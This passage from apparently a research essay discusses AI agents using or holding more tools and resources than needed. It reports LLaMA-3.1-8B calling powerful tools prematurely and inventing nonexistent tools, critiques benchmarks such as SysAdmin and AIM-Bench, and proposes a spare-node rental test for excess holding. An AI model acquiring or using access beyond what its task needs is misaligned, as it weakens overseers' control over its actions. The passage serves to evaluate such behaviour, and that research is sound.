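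The rates depend heavily on the test conditions. LLaMA-3.1-8B used powerful tools too early in 55.9% of tasks in the original experiment and in 12.9% of the same tasks in the second. It also often called tools that didn't exist. Labels reduced the share of tasks it completed from 82.0% to 45.2%. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to firm limits on access, not instead of them.

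Three of these researchers had earlier proposed the running charge for access that an agent holds but doesn't use. The labels test a different idea, because they put a cost on each tool but don't charge the agent for keeping it available. An agent may respond to only one of the two.

### From using resources to holding them

In the tool experiments, researchers decide which tools an agent holds and measure which ones it uses. An agent that never calls a powerful tool gets a perfect score for restraint, even though it could have called one at any time. An agent that gave up its unneeded access at the start would be safer but would get the same score.

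The leftover searches raise the opposite problem, because the agent held a large allowance but its behaviour doesn't show whether it would have paid for one. *SysAdmin* and *CreepScope* examine what agents acquire or keep, but they count a sensible fallback as excess. The stock task in *AIM-Bench* comes closer to measuring a reserve because the model chooses how much to hold and pays for it. But the model uses that stock regularly, whereas a spare node may go unused for dozens of jobs.

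A more direct test would offer an agent the spare node from the running example before each of many simulated jobs, and vary the chance of failure around the break-even rate of 2%. An agent holds too much if it rents the node when the chance of failure is 1%, and too little if it declines at 4%. The tester can see either mistake from the agent's choices, whether or not a node fails.

The same set-up could be used for two of the earlier tests for a hoard: changing the rent, and offering a refund once the main risk has passed. In some jobs the agent should also have to estimate the failure rate from old records, because an agent that decides well when given the rate may still misjudge the rate in practice.
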